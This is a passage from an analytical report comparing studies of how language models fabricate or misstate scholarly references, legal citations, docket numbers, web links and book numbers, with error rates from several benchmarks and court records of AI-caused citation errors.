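GPT-5 fabricated the most fields (2.2%), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 omitted the most (13.8%). Claude's accuracy across all fields was 8.5 points below Gemini's, but the two models produced nearly the same share of flawless entries (53.0% and 53.6%), so Claude's flawed entries must have had more failed fields on average.

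Failures also clustered across the models. When the journal or conference was wrong, the DOI was wrong too in 98% of cases. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the clustering to *wholesale entry substitution*, in which a model retrieves the record of a different paper. Their tally doesn't fit that explanation well. Of the 1,372 entries with any error, only 14 had three or more substituted fields, while 895 had one or two faulty fields of any kind. Blanks account for more than 60% of failures in the benchmark, so the clustering more likely comes from entries that the models left largely empty. In 23 cases the model returned nothing that the software could read as an entry.

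### Familiar papers and new ones

All nine fields were less accurate for recent papers than for popular ones. The gap was largest for page numbers, at 51.8 points, and was 37.8 points for the DOI. It was only 17.5 points for the first author's surname, but the prompt helped keep that field accurate. The year and the journal, which had no such help, had gaps of 31.7 and 30.4 points, almost as much as the DOI.

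The gap between arbitrary and descriptive fields was wider for less familiar papers. The DOI was 7.4 points less accurate than the journal for popular papers and 14.8 points less accurate for recent ones. The gap between pages and journal grew from 4.2 points to 25.6. Some of the wrong page numbers for recent papers may not be invented, since publishers often put an article online with a DOI before they assign it to an issue, and a search could turn up that early record, which lacks final page numbers.

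The models had search tools and used them for 97.4% of entries, so these falls can't be read simply as recall of popular papers but not recent ones. Rao and Callison-Burch couldn't tell whether a model had copied a value from a page it found or recalled it after searching, because the companies' interfaces don't show this. GPT-5 skipped the search and relied on recall alone for 49 entries, 48 of them for popular papers, and got 85.1% of their fields right. It chose when to skip the search, so it would presumably have done worse from recall on a random selection of papers.

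For recent papers, all three models searched more than 97% of the time, but on average only 65.0% of fields were correct. Gemini 3 Flash got 83.4% right, GPT-5 56.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 54.7%. A search tool can therefore make up for most of what a model doesn't know about a new paper, but it didn't for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Recall without a search tool

Testing recall requires removing the search tool, as Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They tested models that eight developers had released between March 2023 and May 2026. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it in full, with title, authors, journal, year and either a PubMed number or a DOI. They accepted any real paper, whether or not it suited the passage.

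In this test the title was part of the answer, not part of the question as it was in Rao and Callison-Burch's test. Topaz and colleagues searched for each title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, reviewed near-matches by hand, and then checked whether the identifiers led to the same paper.

| Outcome | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real title, at least one working identifier | 7,581 | 30.9% |
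| Real title, no working identifier | 2,948 | 12.0% |
| No paper with that title found | 13,580 | 55.4% |
| Model declined | 409 | 1.7% |

Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% named no paper that the researchers could find. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. Individual models ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%, with the highest rate for Ministral 3B, which has about three billion parameters. The overall rate describes this set of models, several of which are old or small, and few people would now choose such models for the task.

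The choice of passages may have raised the rates. Of the 69 missing references, 50 were ones that Topaz and colleagues had already identified as fabricated in the published paper. A sentence that originally carried an invented citation may have no suitable paper to cite, which would make a model more likely to invent one. Some models saw a different mix of passages, and when Topaz and colleagues adjusted for this, the results hardly changed. But they adjusted to the same mix of 50 fabricated references and 19 others, so the adjustment can't show how the models would have done on ordinary passages.

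Those 50 passages are also relevant to the disagreement between Ansari and Tay over whether models repeat fabricated references from the literature. The models rarely did so in this test. Their titles had an average similarity of 0.34 to the published fakes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 0.1% of the identifiers overlapped. This supports Tay's doubts, though some of the older models may have finished training before the papers containing the fakes appeared.

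Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of responses, largely because it declined 52.1% of requests on the grounds that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. Among the references it did supply, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of requests, and the other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, each declined less than 3%. Sonnet 4.5 fabricated 13.0% of its responses, so it produced more fakes than Opus 4.8 on the same requests, but a reference it supplied was more likely to be real.

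### Identifiers against author lists

In 10,529 responses, the title belonged to a real paper. In 2,948 of these, or 28.0%, no identifier led to that paper. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and the heart, but the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. The 2,948 also include responses whose identifiers led nowhere and responses that gave no identifier, so the rate at which models invented identifiers must be lower than 28.0%.

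The rule was also generous in that a response passed if either its PubMed number or its DOI worked. When Topaz and colleagues accepted only PubMed numbers, the share of all responses that passed dropped from 30.9% to 18.0%. Of the 42.9% of responses that named a real paper, about 72% had a working identifier of either kind, but only about 42% had a working PubMed number. Not all of the difference is error, because a model could satisfy the prompt with a DOI alone and some of the papers weren't in PubMed. But we would expect such a difference if models derive some DOIs from the rest of the reference, which they can't do with PubMed numbers.

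Among the references with a working identifier, the journal was correct in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was wrong in 48.3% of those that named individual authors. Typically the first author was right and the model had invented the others. Topaz and colleagues counted a list as correct only if every name given matched the real author in that position by surname and first initial, but they did not penalise a list that stopped early with "et al."

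The 48.3% and the 28.0% have different bases. The 48.3%, which is the figure for authors, covers only references whose identifier worked. This is a favourable selection, because a model that can produce a paper's identifier can probably get its other details right too. Journals and years were less accurate where the title was real but no identifier worked, with the journal right in only 67.7% of responses and the year in 65.0%. The author lists in that group were probably worse as well.

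Among all the real titles, between about 35% and about 63% of author lists were wrong. The lower figure assumes that every author list in the omitted group was correct, and the higher that every one was wrong. Even the lower figure is above the 28.0% for identifiers, so author lists failed more often.

This is strong evidence against the idea that arbitrary strings are the weak part of a reference, but the scoring partly explains it. An author list failed if any name was wrong, whereas the identifier had two chances to pass. If a model had an independent 90% chance of getting each of six names right, it would get the whole list right only 53% of the time. The models' actual errors don't look independent, since they tended to get the first author right and make up the rest. Still, counting correct names instead of correct lists would have given a lower error rate.

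The models' ability to cite a real paper was fairly separate from their ability to name its authors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a real title with a working identifier almost equally often, in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses. Opus 4.6 got the authors right in 78.7% of those references, but Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 28.7%. GPT-5.5 scored 75.8% on the first measure and 68.4% on the second. A checker that looked up the identifier and compared titles would have rated all three models about the same.

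Opus 4.6 got every field right in 54.6% of its responses, the highest share of any model tested. Together, the five models from 2026 did so in 31.8% of their responses.

Searching appears to prevent most of the invented co-authors. When Rao and Callison-Burch rescored their entries to require every author's surname, accuracy was 79.6%. Of the 310 entries that passed on the first author but failed on the full list, a third left authors out and another 27% wrote a name differently. The other 40%, about 4% of all entries, had extra or incorrect names. Topaz and colleagues used different papers, models and scoring, but the drop from nearly half to around 4% is probably too large for those differences alone to explain.

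### What a missing identifier indicates

If models omit identifiers mainly when they don't know them, a missing identifier could be a warning about the rest of the reference. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested this in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with strokes, brain injuries and similar conditions. On 10 March 2026 they asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 for ten recent references on each of ten topics. They switched browsing off and told the models not to fabricate anything. Two specialists checked all 300 references without knowing which model had written each one.

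Of these references, 55.0% contained some error and 28.3% did not exist. DeepSeek-V3 invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. GPT-5.3 had errors in 69% of its references, so more of them were real but misstated than invented.

The ranking is based on only ten conversations per model. Grok-4 made no errors in its references on raised pressure in the skull, then got nine or ten out of ten wrong on each of the next three topics. With results this uneven, a different choice of topics could have changed the totals considerably.

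The identifiers were more informative. The models gave neither a DOI nor a PubMed number for 54.1% of the fabricated references, compared with 14.1% of the fully accurate ones. About 45% of the references without an identifier were fabricated, compared with about 20% of those with one. But a missing identifier was far from conclusive, since over half of the references without one were to real papers.

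How well a missing identifier warned of fabrication also depended on the model. DeepSeek-V3 gave identifiers to all eight of the references it fabricated, so a reader who checked only for missing identifiers would have caught none of them. Across the three models, 39 fabricated references had identifiers, and looking these up would have exposed 36 of the references because the identifier was broken or belonged to something else. Seifi and Seyfi recorded the other three as having working identifiers, which they describe as false reassurance.

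### Older results and a headline from November

People still quote fabrication rates from the first years of chatbots, though hardly anyone now uses the models those rates come from. For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations were fake, compared with 18% of GPT-4's.

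Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, asked three models to find the studies included in 11 published reviews of shoulder injuries. They counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. The rate was 28.6% for GPT-4, 39.6% for GPT-3.5 and 91.4% for Google's Bard. These rates don't account for DOIs, so a reference with an invented DOI could still be counted as real. Rao and Callison-Burch, citing the same study, give a DOI accuracy of only 16–20%.

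In *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, Aljamaan and Malki (2024) scored 500 references on six bibliographic details and on relevance to the question. Titles failed least often, in 33.8% of references, and relevance most often, in 61.6%. The early evidence therefore favoured the view that models handle descriptive fields better than arbitrary ones, at least for titles.

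More recently, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), the weekly digest of a blog that tracks retracted research, ran the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past" on 28 November. The headline most likely refers to *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), which came out on 2 November and reported almost exactly that. The subject and timing match well but don't prove the link.

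Queen and Zou, at Stanford University, took 50 widely cited findings about language models, including Walters and Wilder's 55%, and repeated the original tests on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely cited works that don't exist, though some other models still did. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the study, describes the best current models' fabrication rate as at or approaching zero.

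Queen and Zou classify the finding as *expired*. They use this term when the trend across models has fallen to a fifth or less of the original effect, so a finding can expire while the problem remains serious in individual models. If the effect here is the share of fake citations, the threshold is 11%, a fifth of the original 55%.

Fabricated references nearly disappeared in Queen and Zou's test, but Topaz and colleagues found them in 35.3% of responses from 2026 models. The difference is partly due to which models were tested. The newest model Topaz and colleagues tested came out in May 2026, and Queen and Zou's panel extends four months past that, a long time at the current pace of development.

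The task probably matters more. A model writing a short literature review can choose works it knows well, while a model filling a gap in a specialised biomedical passage has much less choice. GPT-4 scored 18% on the literature reviews in 2023, better than the 2026 models did on the biomedical passages, though it is unlikely to have known the literature better than they do. Queen and Zou's other results support this, as they found that hallucinations in niche subjects had declined in newer models but not disappeared.

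The headline is roughly right for the best models on familiar subjects, but premature for specialised subjects, especially without search. It also covers only whether the cited works exist. A model that cites real papers can still invent co-authors for them, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did. The published record will take longer to recover. Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 non-existent citations.

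### Whether the arbitrary fields are the weak ones

The evidence better fits a slightly different division, between fields that a model can infer and fields that it has to know. A model that knows a paper's subject can narrow the journal down to a few candidates and the year to a short range. Without a search tool, it can't do this for page numbers or a PubMed number, or for the fifth author, even though co-authors are a descriptive field.

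This would explain why invented co-authors were so common without search, and why the accuracy gap between page numbers and journal names widened for unfamiliar papers. It also fits the higher success rate when DOIs counted as well as PubMed numbers. The explanation is still partly a guess, because the benchmark with the best breakdown of fields let the models search, while the test without search didn't score volumes, issues or pages. Repeating Rao and Callison-Burch's prompts with search switched off would test it directly, if the scoring separated blanks from wrong values and covered the whole author list.

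## Legal citations and docket numbers

A court decision has a citation, a docket number and a *holding*, the legal rule that later courts take from it. Researchers can roughly compare a model's error rates on identifiers and prose by asking it for the citation and the holding of the same cases. They can check most of the identifiers against public records, though the free collections have gaps. Lawyers also have a motive to check citations, since finding a fake case in an opponent's brief gives them an advantage.

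### Fourteen questions about real cases

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) sampled 5,000 decisions from each level of the US federal courts: the Supreme Court, the appeals courts, and the district courts, where most lawsuits begin. The samples covered a range of years and regions, so many of the cases were old or little known. The researchers asked fourteen kinds of question of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, none of which could search. All four models date from 2023, so the error rates are outdated, but the differences in error rate between kinds of question are still informative.

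Dahl and colleagues could check responses to nine kinds of question against recorded answers. For the other five, which included the facts of the case and its holding, they took 100 cases from each level, asked each question twice with random variation switched on, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. Contradictory answers can't both be right, so the share of contradictions gives a minimum error rate. This method doesn't detect a mistake that a model makes both times.

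The table gives GPT-4's error rates, as percentages, when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Question | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a real case? | 20.4 | 23.7 | 17.4 |
| Which court decided it? | 0.0 | 49.0 | 82.9 |
| What is its citation? | 62.1 | 72.7 | 61.0 |
| Who wrote the majority opinion? | 79.9 | 95.4 | 92.2 |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 39.9 | 49.4 | Not asked |
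| Which earlier case does it cite? | 92.2 | 93.4 | 95.6 |
| What were the facts? | At least 46 | At least 75 | At least 71 |
| What was the core legal question? | At least 57 | At least 81 | At least 76 |
| What was the holding? | At least 60 | At least 83 | At least 77 |

GPT-4 never named the wrong court for a Supreme Court case because the prompt included the citation, and only Supreme Court decisions appear in the series *U.S. Reports*, so the citation identified the court. Thirteen appeals courts share the *Federal Reporter* and 94 district courts share the *Federal Supplement*, so citations to those series give only the level of the court. GPT-4's error rate was 49% for appeals court cases and 83% for district court cases.

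Models can't easily infer who wrote an opinion from the rest of the prompt. GPT-4 was wrong 80% of the time, compared with 89% for a blind guess among nine justices. Models have similar trouble with a paper's co-authors. On questions with two possible answers, GPT-4 did little better than a coin toss. It got 40% to 49% of outcomes wrong, and 46% of questions about whether two Supreme Court decisions agreed.

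The first row needs careful reading because every case in it was real, so a model that always answered yes would have scored perfectly. GPT-3.5 nearly did, with an error rate of 0.4% on Supreme Court cases. When Dahl and colleagues repeated the question with invented Supreme Court cases, GPT-3.5 accepted 66% of them and GPT-4 accepted none. They attributed GPT-4's result to a bias towards answering no. But GPT-4 also accepted about 80% of the real cases, so it could to some extent distinguish real cases from invented ones, perhaps helped by invented names such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*. It gave the correct citation for only 28% of Supreme Court cases, far fewer than it recognised.

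### Citations against holdings

In the published figures, GPT-4 made errors about equally often on citations and holdings for Supreme Court cases, and more often on holdings for lower-court cases. Averaged over the four models and three court levels, the error rate was 82.9% for citations and at least 82.5% for holdings.

The true rate for holdings is probably not far above that minimum. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, compared 300 of the answers about holdings with the decisions and could confirm only 42 as free of hallucination. That implies an error rate of 86%, if the 300 were a typical mix of models and courts.

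The published error rates understate how often GPT-4's citations were wrong, because Dahl and colleagues counted a refusal as free of error. GPT-4 declined to give a citation for 9.5% of Supreme Court cases, 25.3% of appeals cases and 38.6% of district cases. Of the citations it did give, 69%, 97% and 99% were wrong, respectively. Adding three worked examples to the prompt cut the published error rate for district cases from 61% to 27%, but GPT-4 then declined 73% of the time, and almost every citation it still gave was wrong.

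Excluding refusals, the average citation error rate across the four models rises to about 93%, somewhat above the rate for holdings. Part of this gap comes from how much information the questions included. The holding question included the case's name, citation and year, while the citation question included little more than the name. Many cases share a name, so some citation questions may have had several defensible answers, only one of which counted as correct.

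The evidence from legal cases therefore gives little support to the idea that models are much worse at identifiers than at prose that has to be specific, such as a statement of a court's holding.

Quotations must be exact, and the results for them were at least as bad as for citations. GPT-4 declined to quote from nearly all lower-court decisions. With worked examples in the prompt, it declined less often, but essentially every quotation it then gave was wrong, even from Supreme Court decisions. So high a failure rate suggests that the matching rule was too strict, because GPT-4 must have been able to reproduce a line from at least a few famous opinions.

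### When the model chooses the cases

People drafting a brief usually ask for an argument and let the model pick the cases, rather than asking for the citation of a randomly chosen case. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of request on eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default in the free service. Their 92 requests were for legal documents and were modelled on filings that had got people into trouble in court. They then looked up more than 8,000 citations in CourtListener, a free collection of opinions, and Westlaw, a subscription database.

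A citation counted as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if the citation belonged to a case with a different name. This definition covers fabricated references and mismatched identifiers, but not unsupported claims. The hallucination rate was around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

In Dahl and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 got between 68% and 75% of citations wrong. The difference is probably because a model drafting a document can stick to cases it knows. When drafting, GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, which other cases had cited a median of more than 500 times. Dahl and colleagues also found that error rates fell sharply for about the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases. But obscurity doesn't explain why the rate rose again after mid-2024, because the GPT-4o versions cited the least-known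 cases of all.

The test produced about eleven citations per document, assuming one document per request. At an error rate of 6.57% per citation, about half of all documents of that length would contain at least one bad citation if errors were independent. Newer models also write more citations per document than older ones did.

Rates can be much higher outside US case law. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked 681 mentions of laws and precedents in exam answers by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and found that 34.7% were false. This rate isn't directly comparable with the ChatGPT figures because it covers statutes as well as cases, and because each exam question sets the subject.

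### Research tools that search a case-law database

Legal publishers sell tools that search the publisher's own collection and pass the results to a language model, which writes the answer. This technique is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. LexisNexis advertised its tool as delivering "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested that tool and two from Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), which the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published in 2025.

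Magesh and colleagues assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't choose questions after seeing the answers. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers graded the answers by hand. On a sample of 48, an independent grader agreed with the original grade 85.4% of the time.

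They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations for their main claims as incomplete. The last column below leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
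| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | About 18% | About 47% |

The usually quoted range, 17% to 33%, comes from the fourth column. Ask Practical Law AI looks about as reliable as Lexis+ AI in that column only because it left so many questions without a complete answer. It searched articles by the publisher's own lawyers rather than case law.

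Magesh and colleagues don't report what share of hallucinated answers involved an invented case, but their examples suggest that it was small. None of the 20 false statements they print from the three tools involves an invented case. One, from Westlaw's tool, invents a paragraph of a real bankruptcy rule. The other 19 misstate real law, often by reversing it. Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of the US Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*. It also described the Nebraska Supreme Court as overturning the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

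The researchers chose these 20 examples to illustrate types of error, so the sample isn't random. They also mention another reviewer's report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases dated 2025 before that year began. Still, a tool that answers from retrieved documents has real citations available, so we expect most of its errors to be in what it writes about them.

A citation can be real and still not support the answer it appears in. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke* with a Lexis database number. The case and the number are both real, but a different judge wrote the opinion, and hardly anyone has cited it since.

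Even an accurate description of a real case can mislead if the case doesn't govern the question. Citing law from the wrong court or jurisdiction, or law that a later decision had overruled, contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluations should therefore check whether a source has the authority to support the claim, given the court, the date and the stage of the case. For example, a dissent isn't binding, even if it contains the same sentence as a controlling statute.

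These results are for products tested in spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after. Errors from specialist tools have continued to reach the courts. In *United States v. Farris*, which the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product.

### What courts have caught

Charlotin's database is the main public record of such errors. It includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation alone isn't enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed. The entries include fines, warnings and orders to explain a filing.

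Each entry can record three main kinds of error: *fabricated*, *false quotes* and *misrepresented*. Another label shows whether the error concerned case law, a statute or other legal rule, or something else, such as an exhibit. This report counts both false quotes and misrepresentations as unsupported claims. The categories don't show whether a fabricated case was cited with a real case's number, as *Varghese* was in *Mata v. Avianca*.

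The database has grown quickly. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal-data company. Vaquill counted 4 US entries involving a lawyer in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 entries, and lawyers for 587.

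Of the 50 newest entries at the end of May 2026, 42 recorded a fabrication, 28 a misrepresentation and 14 a false quote. Six recorded false quotes or misrepresentations without any fabrication, and two recorded no category. In 30 of the 42 entries with a fabrication, the court also found a false quote or a misrepresentation. Many of these filings may have resembled *Mata*, where an invented case led the judge to a misused real one.

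It is unclear whether this mix of errors has changed. The five oldest entries, from April to June 2023, all include something invented, and Charlotin lists misrepresentation in three of them. Those proportions are close to those for May 2026, but five entries are too few to show a trend, and two of them describe the errors in free text instead of the current categories. Vaquill's analysis of the downloadable data from October breaks it down by party and year, not by type of error.

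The mix of errors in the database also doesn't show which kinds are most common in legal filings, because the database includes only errors that a court noticed. Most errors by the research tools in Magesh and colleagues' study seem to have been misdescriptions of real law, which courts are most likely to miss.

The totals are also a poor guide to how often models make mistakes. Between early GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1, the share of bad citations in Liu and colleagues' test fell by about three-quarters, while the number of court decisions about such citations rose many times over. Decisions also lag behind the filings they concern. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports $3,000 sanctions in November 2026 over a brief from the previous year.

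### Real cases, false accounts

Many rulings address both invented and misdescribed law. In February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers in *Lexos Media v. Overstock* had violated Rule 11, which governs what lawyers certify when they sign a filing. Their filings contained both fabricated and misrepresented legal authority.

Deleting a fake citation can leave the false statement of law in place. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, the lawyers removed invented cases from a brief but kept the claims those cases had supposedly supported. According to Vaquill, the court ruled in December 2025 that this did not count as a correction and called it a cover-up. The financial penalties totaled $110,204, the largest US figure for a lawyer in Charlotin's database.

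*Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, shows the same problem with real cases. The court ruled on 1 July 2026, according to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026). In January the defendants had told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with an AI tool and filed a corrected version. The correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases unchanged.

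The lawyer insisted that the cited cases were real, and Brinsa also describes them as real. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's ruling in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the defendants had also complained of "fictitious citations", so the original brief may have had some wrong references. If the cases in the corrected brief were all real, checking that they existed would have found nothing wrong. Vice Chancellor Lori Will ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500. The lawyer had chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

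Will had dealt with similar errors before. In an April 2025 letter in *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc*, Will (2025) pointed out that a motion contained several incorrect citations and that some of the authorities did not support the propositions cited.

### How little is known about docket numbers

There is almost no evidence on docket numbers in particular. Dahl and colleagues asked for the volume, reporter and page. Liu and colleagues judged citations by whether the case existed and whether its name matched the citation, and Charlotin's categories don't distinguish between kinds of identifier. None of these three sources gives an error rate for docket numbers.

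The docket numbers that ChatGPT supplied for *Varghese* and *Petersen* in *Mata* belonged to other lawsuits. Liu and colleagues describe a brief that cited a Pennsylvania case called *Tinch* with both a docket number, 1712 EDA 2018, and a Westlaw number. The Westlaw number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a federal case from New York, but that doesn't show whether the docket number was right.

The Westlaw number resembles the reporter citations in *Mata*, where the volume fitted the year but the page belonged to another case. *Dolberry* is dated 28 March 2019, one day after the date given for *Tinch*. If Westlaw assigns its numbers roughly in date order, the wrong number is close to what a case with *Tinch*'s date would have. A person could have made the same mistake by copying from the adjacent line of a list.

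Courts number lawsuits in sequence, so nearly any serial number below the year's total belongs to a real lawsuit. An invented docket number would therefore usually match a real case, as the two in *Mata* did. Most possible DOI suffixes are unregistered, so an invented DOI with a random suffix would usually fail to resolve.

Docket numbers should be at least as hard for language models to recall as page numbers, and probably harder, because lawyers seldom use docket numbers to cite published opinions, so they appear less often in legal writing. A study like Dahl and colleagues' could test this by adding one question, since court records list the docket number beside the case name.

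## Web addresses, book numbers, medical codes and software package names

Researchers know much more about web addresses than about docket numbers, because software can test a link by requesting the page. They have also run large studies of medical codes and software package names, although most of the medical code studies tested models from 2023 or 2024.

### Links that died and links that never existed

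Rao and colleagues estimated that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses had never existed, based on ten systems' answers to 100 research queries in Chinese and English. Eight of the systems were chatbots with a search tool, and the other two were *deep research agents*, which search repeatedly and write long reports. The ten systems produced 23,269 links, but the abstract gives a total of 53,090, which seems to include other systems from the same benchmark.

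The researchers' software requested each page and counted the link as failed if the site didn't respond or returned an error other than 403, which usually means that a site is blocking automated visitors. It then looked for each failed link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy meant that the page had once existed but its link had stopped working. Rao and colleagues classed failed links with no archived copy as hallucinated.

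| System | Links | Failed | Archived, so once real | Never archived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
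| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, search | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

The true shares of invented links could well be lower than the table shows, because the archive misses many real pages and some of the links in the last column may have worked once. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, partly because they didn't count blocked pages as failures. But when they opened a sample of blocked pages in a real browser, 99.7% belonged to working sites, so excluding these pages can't have left out many invented links.

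Of the links from the two deep research agents, 10.7% had never been archived, compared with 4.8% of those from the eight chatbots. But Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight chatbots, so the gap reflects Google's agent more than deep research agents in general.

The four OpenAI models with zeros in the table produced about 110 failed links between them, and the archive had no copy of any of them. A system that copies addresses from search results should occasionally cite a page that has gone offline since the search engine indexed it. Finding no such pages suggests that these models wrote some addresses without retrieving them, though Rao and colleagues couldn't see inside the products to confirm this.

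They also collected 168,021 links from three newer models, which had answered experts' questions in 32 fields. About 8.2% of the links failed, with rates ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. But the researchers took these links from the search tools' records, not from the text of the answers. The failures therefore mainly reflect how out of date the search indexes were, and provide little evidence about what the models invented.

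### Giving the model a link checker

Rao and colleagues then gave the three newer models urlhealth, an 83-line link checker, and let them replace bad links before finishing an answer. On 435 of the experts' questions, the share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

GPT-5.1 looks worse in the paper's breakdown by type of link, which lists 1.8% of its links as probably invented and another 0.6% as dead. Both figures are shares of all the links the model proposed, so they may include some it later replaced. Paywalls, blocks on automated visitors and similar obstacles also prevented the checker from classifying 10% to 20% of each model's links.

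A checker helps only if the model acts on the results. In a preliminary test, GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, called the checker but kept proposing links the checker had flagged. Some invented links remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5% of the links in the model's final answers still failed.

### Finding one particular page

The systems in those tests could cite any page, but the Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test from February 2025 in which each excerpt had only one right answer. The centre, which studies digital journalism at Columbia University, took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Staff chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the article in the first three results.

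The tools the Tow Center tested answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, and more than half of Gemini's responses contained fabricated or broken addresses. The Tow Center didn't separate invented addresses from dead ones, but link rot probably explains few of the failures, because Google could still find the articles.

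DeepSeek's tool instead attributed the excerpt to the wrong source 115 times out of 200. A link checker would pass any of those answers that linked to a real page.

Grok 3's 77% rate of error pages is far higher than any rate in Rao and colleagues' table, but the tasks are too different to compare the rates directly. As with legal citations, choosing any suitable source is easier than identifying a particular one. All eight search tools have also changed a great deal since early 2025.

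### Book numbers and drug codes

The studies of scholarly references by Rao and Callison-Burch, Topaz and colleagues, and Seifi and Seyfi recorded DOIs or PubMed numbers but not ISBNs, so they give no error rate for book numbers. A model should learn the publisher's part of an ISBN more easily than the part for a single title, because the publisher's part recurs in all its books. Similarly, models get the volume of a law report right more often than the page. Under the publisher number 306, for example, five digits remain for the title, which allows 100,000 possibilities, and a wrong guess may belong to another of the publisher's books. The check digit can catch some invented numbers, since a randomly chosen final digit is right only one time in ten.

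Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024) proposed testing language models on RxNorm, a US catalogue that gives each drug a number, in *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, but their experiment covered other vocabularies. The nearest evidence on drug codes comes from the codes hospitals use for diagnoses and procedures.
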